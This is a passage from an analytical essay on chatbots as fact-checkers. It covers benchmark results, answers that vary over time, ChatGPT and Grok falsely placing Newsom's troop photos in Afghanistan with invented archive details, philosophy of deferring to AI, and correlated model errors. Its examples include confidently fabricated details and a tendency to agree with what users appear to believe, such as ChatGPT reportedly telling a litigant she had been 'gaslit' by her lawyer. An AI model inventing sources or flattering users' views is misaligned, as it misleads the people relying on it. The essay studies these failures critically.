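Results look much worse in other tests. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that in Forum AI's study of four chatbots, nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error. A long answer can fail this test because of one wrong date, even if its conclusion is right. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims in the news and found that the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. But NPR judged that chatbots did surprisingly well in its test on foreign propaganda.

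An assistant that answered "false" to everything would get a perfect score on a test built entirely from false claims. It would do poorly on X, where Wack and Warren found that Grok rated 40.0% of the questioned posts true and 37.9% false. Measuring accuracy therefore requires knowing how often assistants reject true claims as well as how often they accept false ones.

Whoever writes a test also influences its result, because the choice of questions determines which side appears to spread more falsehoods, even if each item is factually sound. The opinion site Issues & Insights (2026) published a 100-question test in which every assistant except Grok repeated more falsehoods from the political left than from the right. One question was about the share of US households with children in which a child goes hungry because of poverty on an average day. The answer key, citing the Department of Agriculture,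 put the figure at 0.19%, and all the assistants chose the correct option, "less than 1%". A question about the whole year, or about families who struggle to afford food, would have a higher answer and could reveal errors by people who play down child poverty.

### Answers that change from day to day

Most of these tests can't show whether an assistant would give the same answer tomorrow. To reduce variation, DeVerna and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, to zero. In ordinary use, answers can change because of this randomness, because a search returns different pages, or because the company has updated the model.

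The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested the accuracy and consistency of leading chatbots by asking them the same questions every day for ten weeks. For its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), staff assessed the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand, comparing them with their own benchmark answers. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

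The team used five criteria: factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility (which includes balance on questions that matter to democracy). To be consistent, a chatbot had to give materially the same answer over time and when the team reworded the question. Timeliness needs its own criterion because the correct answer can change. If a benefit rate rises on Monday, a chatbot that still gives Sunday's rate is wrong even though its answer is consistent.

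In Full Fact's benchmark, many chatbot answers were accurate and reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions. But answers were clearly inconsistent in "a handful of cases", including one where a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Chatbots also presented old policies and figures as current. The benchmark's 22 questions are too few to give a dependable error rate for any one topic, but they can reveal inconsistency that a single round of questions would miss.

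Asking an assistant the same question again helps users only if its errors vary from one answer to the next. If each answer independently has an 80% chance of being right, a user who asks three times and takes the majority answer will be right about 90% of the time. But if the assistant is always right on 80% of questions and always wrong on the rest, asking again only makes its wrong answers seem more reliable. Real assistants probably make both kinds of error, and a score of 80% from a single round doesn't distinguish them.

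An earlier Full Fact trial found examples of both. From February 2026, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models about claims they were about to debunk, then asked again after publishing the article. They recorded 39 major errors in five months, but an error rate can't be calculated without the total number of questions. Most errors involved images and videos, but some concerned public bodies. One Gemini model attributed statements about flags being "racist, exclusionary" to City of York Council, which had never published them. Grok misread a Manchester City Council lease notice as evidence that work on a project called Number 10 North began before Andy Burnham, now prime minister, won his seat in Parliament.

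Grok corrected the error about the lease after the fact-check appeared. But it continued to say that a fabricated image of a human chain at a power station in Iran was real. In another case it dropped an invented quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then claimed that he wasn't the mayor.

OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had tested the API rather than the ordinary ChatGPT experience, and that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image files. Google said the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retried them. These are reasonable objections to treating the trial as a measure of consumer products, though Google's retest came after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors. A chatbot may also perform better through the API than in ordinary use, as Grok did in the study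 by Renault and colleagues.

### The National Guard photographs

A dispute in June 2025 provides an example of an error about a government's conduct. President Trump had sent National Guard troops to Los Angeles in response to protests against immigration raids. On 9 June, the *San Francisco Chronicle* published photographs of troops sleeping on floors. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, reposted them and accused Trump of sending the troops without fuel, food, water or a place to sleep.

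*How AI chatbots falsely described photos Gavin Newsom shared of sleeping troops* (Tuquero, 2025) traced a false claim about the photographs to ChatGPT and Grok. Some X users had replied that they were from the US withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021, under President Biden. ChatGPT's answer, shown in a screenshot, titled the photographs "Afghanistan Evacuation (image 1 of 3)" and placed them at Kabul's airport. It also dated the photograph 19 August 2021 and stated that a US military image library had supposedly posted it three days later.

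These details made the answer look well researched, but also easy to check. Tuquero, who reported the story for PolitiFact, searched the library for those dates and found neither photograph. A reverse image search found no copies online from before 9 June. Lead Stories' *Photo of Sleeping Troops, Shared by Gavin Newsom, Do NOT Show Afghanistan* (2025) checked all 78 images that the library had labelled "Afghanistan Evacuation" and posted on 22 August 2021, and neither photograph was among them. The woman who had posted the screenshot did her own image search and accepted that the pictures weren't from Afghanistan.

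A test containing only false claims would have missed this error, because the chatbots rejected a true claim. Both chatbots made the same mistake, so a user who checked one against the other would have become more confident in it. The mistake also made it appear that Newsom had faked a complaint about Trump's treatment of troops, and it shifted the blame to Biden.

The correction established that the photographs were recent, but they couldn't prove Newsom's claim that the troops lacked food, water or fuel. The *Chronicle* relied on an unnamed source and didn't identify where the photographs were taken.

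Grok did better with other posts about the protests. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, it correctly identified a video shared by Senator Ted Cruz as probably dating from 2020. It also traced a photograph of bricks to a Malaysian building supplier, citing existing fact-checks. The photographs of the troops were new that day, so there were no earlier fact-checks to find, and the *Chronicle* report that could have settled the matter was only hours old.

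DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts from the start of the war and found that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting verdicts. The newsletter Indicator advises against relying on any single Grok judgement about breaking news or images of conflict, though it says Grok may be right more often than wrong over many posts.

### Which claims have an answer key

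Evidence on claims about courts is thin. These tests score assistants on politicians' statements, viral posts and news events, not on whether a court decided a case correctly. The closest evidence comes from Full Fact's questions about rules, such as those on voter ID. Full Fact found that several models applied rules from one part of the UK to the whole country. An assistant that made a similar mistake in a legal dispute could judge a court by a law that didn't bind it.

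It is easy to test whether an assistant reports the law correctly, because questions such as who won *Brown v. Allen*, what the majority held and who dissented have right answers. Testing whether it is right that the Court erred is much harder. Researchers could ask it about lower-court rulings and count later reversals as proof of error, but, as Jackson's opinion implies, that would only measure how well it predicts judges, even if they used only pending appeals so that it couldn't look up the result. Lawyers could grade the reasoning instead. They would probably disagree most about the current disputes that people most want settled, and their disagreement would limit how much a score means, as it does with fact-checkers.

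Factual claims are best suited to accuracy scoring, if the scorer establishes what the claim means and has evidence from outside the institution in dispute. The president's inflation figure meets both conditions once he says which three-month rate he meant. Newsom's claim that the troops had no food would meet them only if someone independent had seen the supplies.

Evaluative claims can't be scored for accuracy, because a benchmark that marks "dismissing the statistics chief was a bad decision" as correct only measures whether the assistant agrees with the person who wrote the answer key. A researcher could still usefully test an assistant's care and even-handedness by checking whether it gets the facts of the dismissal right, includes the best arguments on each side, and gives the same answer when the president belongs to the other party.

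## When it is reasonable to defer to an assistant

To be worth believing, a source has to be right more often than the person who consults it, and that person needs some way of knowing this. Philosophers developed the argument for deferring to such sources with human experts in mind and took its main idea from a theory of political authority.

### From obedience to belief

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority deserves obedience if people would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying it than by working out each case themselves. One of his examples was an arbitrator, whom two people ask to weigh the arguments on both sides and decide their dispute. The decision has to replace those arguments, because arbitration would be pointless if the loser could reconsider them and then disregard the decision.

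Linda Zagzebski applied this idea to belief. In *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*, Popowicz quotes the key condition from her 2012 book, that an authority's belief gives me a reason that "replaces my other reasons" on the question. Letting an authority's judgement replace your own reasons, instead of weighing it with them, is called pre-emption. Suppose someone guesses that inflation was 6% and then hears from a price economist that it was 3%. On Zagzebski's view, they should believe 3%, because settling on 4% would mix a worse estimate into a better one.

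The reasoning behind this is called the track-record argument. For example, suppose a person is right on 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions about official claims, an assistant is right on 90, and their errors are unrelated.

| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 54 | 6 |
| Person wrong | 36 | 4 |

The person and the assistant disagree on 42 questions, and the assistant is right on 36. A person who always follows the assistant scores 90, one who overrides it in every disagreement scores 60, and one who overrides it in a random half of them scores 75 on average. To beat 90, the person has to recognise some of the six questions that only they got right. If they correctly overrode the assistant on four of those six and wrongly overrode it on two others, they would score 92.

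These numbers support following the assistant's answer, but they don't quite support pre-emption. A person who weighed both opinions correctly would also side with the assistant in all 42 disagreements and score 90. They would be about 86% confident in those cases (36 out of 42) and 93% confident when the two agreed (54 out of 58). Someone who practised pre-emption would be 90% confident throughout, which is too high when the two disagree and too low when they agree. The person's own opinion is useful here because it carries information the assistant didn't have. If the assistant had already considered everything the person knew, counting that knowledge again would be a mistake. Whether the person's opinion should affect their confidence therefore depends largely on whether the assistant has seen their reasons.

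### Knowing when a source is better than you

An overall score of 90% can also hide poor accuracy on the cases that matter. An assistant that got 97% of routine questions and 50% of hard ones right would average about 90% if hard questions made up 15% of the total. A person who was right on 60% of the hard questions would do better on those by not deferring to the assistant.

Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, treats authority as relative to a person, a field and a time. He also requires a substantial gap between the authority and the person deferring. If one person is right 80% of the time and another 78%, we wouldn't normally call the first an authority for the second, even though the first person's better track record would still slightly favour deferring.

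An assistant is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Users could then see which of its verdicts are uncertain, which would help them find the cases where overriding it makes sense. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) call the reliability and calibration of language models highly consequential because people often use these models in place of search. They work at Google, which makes Gemini. Current assistants fall short of this standard because they often fail to warn users when the evidence is vague.

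A person also needs evidence about the source before deferring to it. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) describes a tension between using evidence to identify an authority and then believing it on its authority. The two are compatible if the evidence is about the source rather than the question. For example, I can learn from a published test that a system interprets price data well, even if I can't do so myself. But my deference is only as reliable as the test, and it is justified only for the questions the test covered.

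### Whether a language model can be an authority

The argument so far depends only on how often an assistant gives right answers. On the usual philosophical account, an authority must also know or understand more than a novice does, and knowing requires beliefs, which language models probably lack. Yet people rely on assistants much as they rely on experts.

The philosopher Rico Hauswald set out this conflict in a 2025 article. According to Mizrahi's *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025), Hauswald saw three ways to resolve it: deny that language models are authorities, grant that they have beliefs, or change the definition of an authority. He chose the third. On his account, deferring to a model means treating its output as an indicator of truth strong enough for the user to adopt the view it suggests. The output has to be reliably related to the facts, but the model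 doesn't have to believe anything.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that this definition is too broad. A tree's rings reliably indicate its age, so they would count as an authority on it. Bell would leave the concept of authority unchanged and reason about an assistant as if it were a human witness, except where a difference between the two matters. To choose between two assistants that disagree, a user would ask what people ask about rival experts: which has the better record, what other sources conclude, and whether either is biased.

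Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that expertise requires a kind of understanding that AI systems don't have and intellectual abilities that they don't display. According to the University of Zurich's *New Publication*, they still allow AI "weak authority" in certain contexts. They would grant full authority to a human and an AI system together, if the human has properly made the system part of their own thinking. A labour economist who uses an assistant to gather price data and notices when a number looks wrong might qualify, but somebody who tags Grok and pastes its reply into an argument would not.

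One of Mizrahi's two further reasons against deferring to assistants is that language models may be "bullshit machines". In philosophy, bullshit is talk produced without regard for whether it is true, and Mizrahi argues that such output deserves no epistemic respect. Hauswald responded in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, a philosophy journal, asking in the title of the article why there shouldn't be reliable bullshit machines. A thermometer has no regard for truth either, but people rightly trust its readings because somebody has checked it against other thermometers.

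Mizrahi's other reason is that a model can't take responsibility for what it tells people. Sparrow and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. This seems too strong if a user treats the answer as an instrument reading, since tree rings can justify a belief without anyone accepting responsibility for them. But an instrument reading is useful only to someone who knows how reliable the instrument is, so the user still needs to know the assistant's track record.

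This dispute matters less on the view of Majszak and Sartori (2026). In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, they defend comparing AI to experts, but only to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that the same system could be both an expert and a scientific instrument. That is probably enough for a person deciding whether to believe an answer about inflation. The critics' points still affect how far a good record can be relied on. A source that suffers for its mistakes has a reason to find them. An expert who understands price indices can also cope with a new kind of index, while a system that has only done well on the old ones may not.

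### Lange's case against pre-emption

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, agrees with Hauswald that AI can be an authority but rejects pre-emption. He thinks three standard objections to pre-emption are stronger when the authority is an AI system.

The first mistake is uncritical deference. Any expert can miss something a layperson knows, but users may assume that a system with an impressive record has already taken their reasons into account. In the example of the 100 questions, this mistake would lead someone to throw away useful information.

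Lange's second worry is entrenchment. A person who has learned to defer to a bad authority, and to set aside every reason for doubting it, may never stop deferring. Lackey's *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* raises the related problem of an expert who preys on the people who defer. Lange thinks AI makes entrenchment harder to notice because it shapes what users see and shows no hesitation or self-doubt. That describes a medical image classifier better than a chatbot, since assistants do hedge and their answers sometimes change from day to day. But most users ask only once, so they wouldn't see the answers change.

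The last objection is that, under pre-emption, a person's own reasons stop supporting their beliefs, even if the person still remembers those reasons. Popowicz reports Zagzebski's reply that people sometimes have to choose between having more true beliefs and having beliefs that reflect all their evidence, and should choose the true beliefs. Lange answers that a human expert at least works within a shared framework, so others can partly reconstruct the expert's reasoning, whereas an opaque system takes away the user's reasons without supplying any. Assistants do supply reasons, usually with links, but those reasons may not be what produced the answer, and the linked pages don't always support it.

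Lange's alternative is to treat an AI system's verdict as one reason among others. He would have users withhold or reconsider deference in any of four situations:

1. The question lies outside the field in which the system has proved itself.
2. Evidence suggests that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
3. A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

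Otherwise, the user defers. The rule therefore looks more like pre-emption with exceptions than like weighing, and defenders of pre-emption also allow exceptions. Jäger describes three from Thomas Grundmann, who allows a layperson to reject an authority's claim because other authorities disagree, because it contains a logical mistake, or because it implies something false in another field. Lange's main addition is the user's own evidence about the question.

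A person's own judgement is worth keeping as evidence because equally reliable sources can disagree. If two systems that are each right 90% of the time give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, their answers cancel out, and the person's own judgement, right 60% of the time, is the best guide left.

The rule also applies only to systems that have earned authority status. Lange expects few current systems to qualify, because they need sustained accuracy in their field, continuing checks, and some way for users to notice when something has gone wrong. He thinks narrow medical imaging systems come close. The standard is much harder to meet for a general-purpose assistant that answers questions about everything from vaccines to Turkish law, and such an assistant may meet it for one question but not the next.

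### Inflation, a receipt and a court ruling

The president's inflation figure is a good case for deferring to an assistant. Researchers have tested assistants on politicians' statistics, the data are public, and few users know anything about the price index that the assistant couldn't find. A shopper whose groceries went up by 10% has evidence about only one household's basket. Popowicz similarly argues that laypeople learn little about quarks from watching everyday objects. If the assistant explains how it interpreted the figure and links to the data, most people can reasonably take its word.

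Users have less reason to defer when the assistant's answer depends on the agency in dispute. An assistant that judged the CDC's claims about vaccines by reading the CDC's website would be biased in the way Lange describes, even if its overall score were good. Assistants also sometimes contradict one another, so a user who asks two of them may find reason not to defer. Even if they agree about a photograph taken that morning, the user should probably not defer, because assistants have done badly on breaking news.

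Users' own evidence matters most when the claim is about them. Popowicz contrasts the physicist with a doctor, whose patient has symptoms that the doctor can't feel. Suppose a benefits agency rejects someone's application for missing a deadline, and the applicant has a dated receipt. The assistant hasn't seen the receipt, so it would be foolish to trust its general answer about the agency's reliability over the receipt. Lange's suggestion to give the system the missing information and ask again is sensible, but models' answers tend to agree with what users seem to believe. The applicant would do better to supply the agency's letter and the receipt together, without revealing which side they are on.

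Legal claims are harder. An assistant may be good at reporting what a statute says or which judge dissented, and a user can often check this in a minute. But assistants have no accuracy record on whether the court was wrong to reinstate the statistics chief, so under Lange's rule the user should not defer. There are two more reasons not to defer under this rule. Several assistants have made the same error of applying the rules of one part of the UK to the whole country. And the court, which heard both sides and read a file that the assistant may never have seen, disagrees with anyone who thinks it erred.

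A user who doesn't defer to an assistant still has to work out what to believe. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, argues that the public isn't equipped to judge disagreements between experts. If that is right, a user who faces a majority opinion, a dissent and an assistant's answer favoring the dissent should mostly stay undecided about which side was correct. The user can still learn a lot from the assistant about what the judges disagreed on, and can accept that the ruling is binding.

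When a claim is evaluative, pre-emption leaves out part of the answer. Popowicz points out that some questions depend on the perspective of the person asking. A doctor can tell a patient how long each treatment is likely to extend their life, but whether a longer life is worth a lower quality of life depends on what the patient values. Similarly, an assistant could be an authority on what happened to public trust after other governments dismissed their chief statisticians, but it can't replace a citizen's view of how much the independence of statisticians matters compared with elected officials' control. Every user has "reasons that the system didn't consider" here, including their own values. If there are objective moral truths, an assistant could be better at finding them, but users couldn't know that it was, because there is no agreed list of moral truths to test it on.

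### When the record comes from the institution itself

The track-record argument often fails for claims that an institution erred, because the record measures agreement with that institution. If researchers score an assistant against the rulings of a country's highest court and it gets 90%, that score is no reason to trust it when it concludes that the court was wrong, because the test counted every such conclusion as an error. The same is true of a system scored against official statistics. To show that an assistant can catch an agency's mistakes, a test has to include mistakes that somebody established without relying on the agency.

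The institution may also be a better source than the assistant. Jäger thinks that much of what holds for individual authorities also holds for groups such as specialist teams and scientific communities, and a statistics bureau is a team of specialists with data that no outsider has. If the track-record argument is a reason to defer to whoever is right more often, it may be a reason to defer to the bureau.

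When official errors are rare, even an accurate assistant can usually be wrong when it concludes that an agency erred. If 20 of 1,000 official figures are wrong and an assistant judges each figure correctly 90% of the time, it will catch 18 of the errors but also reject 98 of the 980 correct figures. Only 18 of its 116 findings of error, or about 16%, will be right. Someone who knew only that the assistant was "90% accurate" would trust those findings far too much.

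However, people ask about the official figures that look suspicious, not a random sample. If 300 of the 1,000 were wrong, the same assistant would catch 270 errors and reject 70 correct figures, so 79% of the errors it reported would be real. How far to trust a verdict that an institution erred therefore depends heavily on how often the institution errs in disputed cases, and there are no good figures for that. A user can still ask the assistant what specific mistake the agency made. An economist, or sometimes the user, can check a claim such as "It double-counted the March data." If the check confirms the mistake, the user can believe the verdict for that reason, and the assistant's record hardly matters.

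### Comparison with the alternatives

A defender can reply that these objections compare assistants with an ideal source, such as a constitutional lawyer. Most people who ask Grok about a court ruling would otherwise have asked a friend, believed the post they were reading, or gone with their first impression. In NPR's test on foreign propaganda, chatbots failed about half as often as search engines. If the real alternative is worse, telling people not to rely on the assistant seems perverse.

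The reply is largely right about factual claims. The track-record argument compares an assistant with a person's other sources, and someone whose other source is an anonymous account on X can gain from asking an assistant even if it is less than 90% accurate. People also don't have time to investigate every claim about grocery prices, and Jäger quotes Zagzebski's remark that deference is often just a "strategy for intellectual economy".

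But being better than a rumour is a low standard, and it doesn't justify replacing one's own reasons with an assistant's verdict. If an assistant is right 65% of the time on a certain kind of yes-or-no question and the user 60%, and their errors are unrelated, a user who disagrees with the assistant should be only about 55% confident that it is right. The user also has options besides rumour and the assistant's verdict. They could read the judgment or the agency's data, often through a link in the assistant's own answer, and using an assistant to find these sources is different from accepting its verdict.

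*Who Checks the Fact Checkers* argues that people regulate information in public debate by contesting one another's claims, and that relying on AI to fight misinformation could foreseeably damage this network of human intermediaries. This is a further difficulty with treating the assistant as a replacement for them. A user may find Grok faster than a newspaper and no less accurate, but Grok's answer depends on the newspaper's reporter having gone to court.

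For legal and evaluative claims, nobody can show that an assistant is right about judicial error more often than a friend is, because there is again no answer key. The assistant may still be the better adviser in other ways, since it was probably trained on more of the case law than the friend has read, and it can set out the losing side's best argument when asked, which many friends can't or won't do.

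The reasonable amount of care also depends on what the person will do with the answer. Jäger notes that people choose their authorities more carefully when their lives depend on being right. Someone settling an argument about whether an agency's deadline was lawful can accept an assistant's answer and lose little if it is wrong. The applicant with the receipt, who may lose months of benefits by failing to appeal in time, should read the agency's rules and talk to a benefits adviser, even if the assistant answers confidently that the agency was right.

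## What happens when millions consult the same assistant

A person who is right less often than an assistant can become more accurate by following it, but a large group can become less accurate when many of its members do so. People who judge a claim separately make different mistakes, and many of these cancel out in a vote or a majority opinion. But if many people rely on the same source, they repeat its mistakes together, and these *correlated errors* do not cancel out.

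### The jury theorem

*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) restates the French mathematician Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem for a majority vote between two answers, one of them right. If every voter decides independently and has the same better-than-even chance of being right, a larger group is more likely to choose the right answer, and its chance of doing so approaches certainty as the group grows.

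Suppose people are judging whether a statistics agency miscounted, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority in a group of five will be right 68% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98%. With 1,001 people, the majority will be wrong on fewer than one in a billion such questions.

Now suppose that a share *q* of a very large group copies one assistant that is right 90% of the time, and that a share *p* = 0.6 of the others is right. The majority is right whenever the assistant is. When the assistant is wrong, all the copiers are wrong too, so only *p*(1 − *q*) of the whole group is right. The majority is still right only if that share is more than 1/2, which requires *q* to be below 1 − 1/(2*p*), or about 17%.

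| Share copying the assistant | Average person's accuracy | Share with the right answer when the assistant errs | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 54% | Almost always |
| 20% | 66% | 48% | 90% |
| 50% | 75% | 30% | 90% |
| 100% | 90% | 0% | 90% |

When the share of copiers rises from 10% to 20%, the average person becomes more accurate, but the majority goes from almost never being wrong to being wrong a tenth of the time. No copier has a reason to stop, because using their own judgement would make them less accurate and one vote would hardly ever change the result.

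Small groups don't face this conflict. Five people who decide separately do much worse than the assistant, and it takes about 40 people to match it. A family arguing about an inflation figure should probably ask the assistant, but an electorate has more to lose from relying on the same assistant.

The threshold also depends on how hard the question is. If people are right 80% of the time, the majority will still be right when the assistant errs, as long as fewer than 37.5% of people copy it. If they are right only 52% of the time, the limit is about 4%. Karge's calculations suggest that the problem would be hard to notice. In the simplest version of the model, where the source is no more accurate than its followers, the correlation between two people's votes is *q*². At the 17% threshold that is about 0.03, which a survey could easily miss.

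Copying the assistant can also make a group more accurate. Suppose most people misunderstand how the agency counts, so that each is right only 40% of the time. If they all judge independently, the majority of a large group will almost certainly be wrong. Once more than a sixth of the group copies the assistant, the majority is right whenever the assistant is, which is 90% of the time.

Even without an assistant, people don't judge independently, because they share newspapers, parties and friends. Suppose 30% of a large group repeats whatever one broadcaster reports, the broadcaster is right 70% of the time, and everyone else decides alone with a 60% chance of being right. The majority is then right only when the broadcaster is, 70% of the time. If all the broadcaster's followers switch to an assistant that is right 90% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time too. If only half of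 them switch, the majority is wrong only when the broadcaster and the assistant both err, so it is right 97% of the time, provided that their errors are unrelated. In this example, the group does best when people rely on different sources, even though one source is less accurate.

On most disputes, the public is probably still well below the 17% threshold. About a tenth of people use any chatbot for news in a given week, and few of them will ask about the same court ruling. But a much smaller share could matter on a question where people are barely better than chance.

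### Monoculture and early agreement

The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan found a similar conflict in hiring. In their 2021 model of algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers use the same algorithm, employers can rank applicants themselves or use a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately. Each employer may do better by using the algorithm, yet together they can end up with worse hires than if none had used it. An employer whose first choice has gone elsewhere would benefit from a new ranking of the remaining applicants, but the shared algorithm supplies the next name on the same list.

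Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated a market where firms use different models and each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random, around 20% received none. Some of those applicants were surely unqualified, so not every exclusion was an error. Peng and Garg also argue that applicants can benefit from monoculture on average, because those with several offers can choose where to work. But if one assistant dismisses a benefits applicant's valid complaint, that person could be in the same position as a jobseeker whom every firm rejects.

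The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied a different danger, that a group may agree too soon. In his simulations, scientists test two treatments without knowing which is better and share results with the colleagues they are connected to. Densely connected groups agree faster but settle on the worse treatment more often. A run of unlucky results can persuade everyone to abandon the better treatment, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor later found that this happens only under fairly narrow conditions, mainly when the treatments are hard to tell apart and evidence is scarce.

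Breaking news often meets those conditions. When ChatGPT and Grok wrongly said that photographs of sleeping National Guard troops were taken in Afghanistan, reporters doubted the answer and searched the image library. Had they accepted it, the error might have lasted much longer. An assistant that gives the whole public a verdict within minutes connects people about as densely as possible, so its early mistakes are especially harmful if they discourage people from looking further.

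### Whether different assistants make the same mistakes

Using different assistants helps only if they fail on different questions. Suppose 15% of a large group copies one assistant and 15% copies another. Each assistant is right 90% of the time, and everyone else decides alone with a 60% chance of being right. The majority is wrong only when both assistants are wrong. That happens on 1% of questions if their errors are unrelated, and on about 6% if their errors have a correlation of 0.56.

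Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on picking the better of two responses to a prompt. Each model got 91–93% of the choices right, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By a standard formula, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* their average error correlation, the three models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Some of the overlap may reflect mistakes in the benchmark, since models that all correctly reject a wrong answer key appear to share an error.

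More accurate models may share more of their errors. Kim and colleagues examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. The overlap was greater for more accurate pairs, even when the models came from different companies.

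Models also tend to make the same mistakes on legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a user who didn't know the law couldn't have told which one was right. The study tested whether models know the law, though, not whether they can judge if a court misapplied it.

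People who consult several assistants may be strongly persuaded when they all agree. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, which is a basic step in checking a claim against a source. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human annotators 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same average accuracy would have been right about 99.99% of the time. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that a user sees the same thing whether every adviser is right or every adviser is wrong.

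Disagreement among advisers can be a poor warning sign of error. If 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers will dissent on about 61% of questions. A user who trusts only near-unanimous answers would reject many correct verdicts from independent advisers and accept wrong ones from advisers that make the same mistakes.

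Some measurements exaggerate the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between older versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome (0 or 1) from the predicted probability, so two forecasters who both say 50% always have identical errors, even if neither could have known more. Part of the correlation may therefore come from unpredictable events.

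Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open on the forecasting site Metaculus both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The human forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but their general movement towards the truth could explain the shift. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus users were also far more accurate than the models, and people who know less about a subject may copy the models more.

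Some pairs of assistants make largely unrelated errors. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's error scores across 62 tasks, while a cluster of other models averaged 0.90. But users can't tell from company names whether two models' errors are independent. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma model and a Qwen model made more similar errors in a fact-checking experiment than two Qwen models of different sizes did.

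Adding weaker models doesn't necessarily help either. In Hossain and colleagues' test, a panel of six leading models and five weaker open ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Researchers who check one assistant against another face the same problem. Wack and Warren caution that the agreement they found between Grok and Perplexity overstates accuracy wherever both err in the same direction. People checking a verdict would usually do better to consult the statute or the agency's data than to ask another assistant.

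For evaluative questions, the worry is that assistants will all frame a dispute in the same way. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended prompts. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the original work compared these answers with responses to unrelated prompts, so much of the similarity came simply from answering the same question. Some similarity remained under a stricter comparison, but changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers. They leave open whether the hivemind is real. Users who ask for a wider range of views on whether the president should have dismissed the statistics chief can therefore get one, though most probably won't ask.

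### Cheap scrutiny and reopened disputes

Courts and agencies have to deal with the combined effect of all these consultations. Checking an official decision once took a lawyer, an economist or a lot of spare time, but now anyone can get a first opinion in a minute. When official errors are rare, most of the errors that even an accurate assistant reports aren't real. Suppose an agency refuses a million benefit claims, 20,000 of them wrongly, and every claimant asks an assistant that is right 90% of the time. If everyone it encouraged to appeal did so, the appeals office would receive 116,000 cases, of which 18,000 would be justified.

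The 18,000 corrections may still justify the 116,000 reviews if reviewing a claim takes an hour and a wrongly refused applicant loses a year's income. The calculation changes if the assistant's errors are correlated. An assistant that misread the relevant rule in the agency's favour could tell all 20,000 people that the refusal was correct. Few of them would appeal, and the agency might take that as a sign that it was doing well. If they had asked different advisers, at least some would probably have complained.

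Courts have more to lose from repeated challenges, because part of their job is to end disputes whether or not everyone accepts the answer. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes an insurer's lawsuit against the maker of ChatGPT over an attempt to reopen a settled case. The insurer, Nippon Life, alleges that Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024 and asked her lawyer a year later about reopening it. The lawyer told her she had signed away the right to do so. She then allegedly uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit". According to the insurer, ChatGPT answered that she had, and she dismissed her lawyers and used it to draft a motion to reopen the case.

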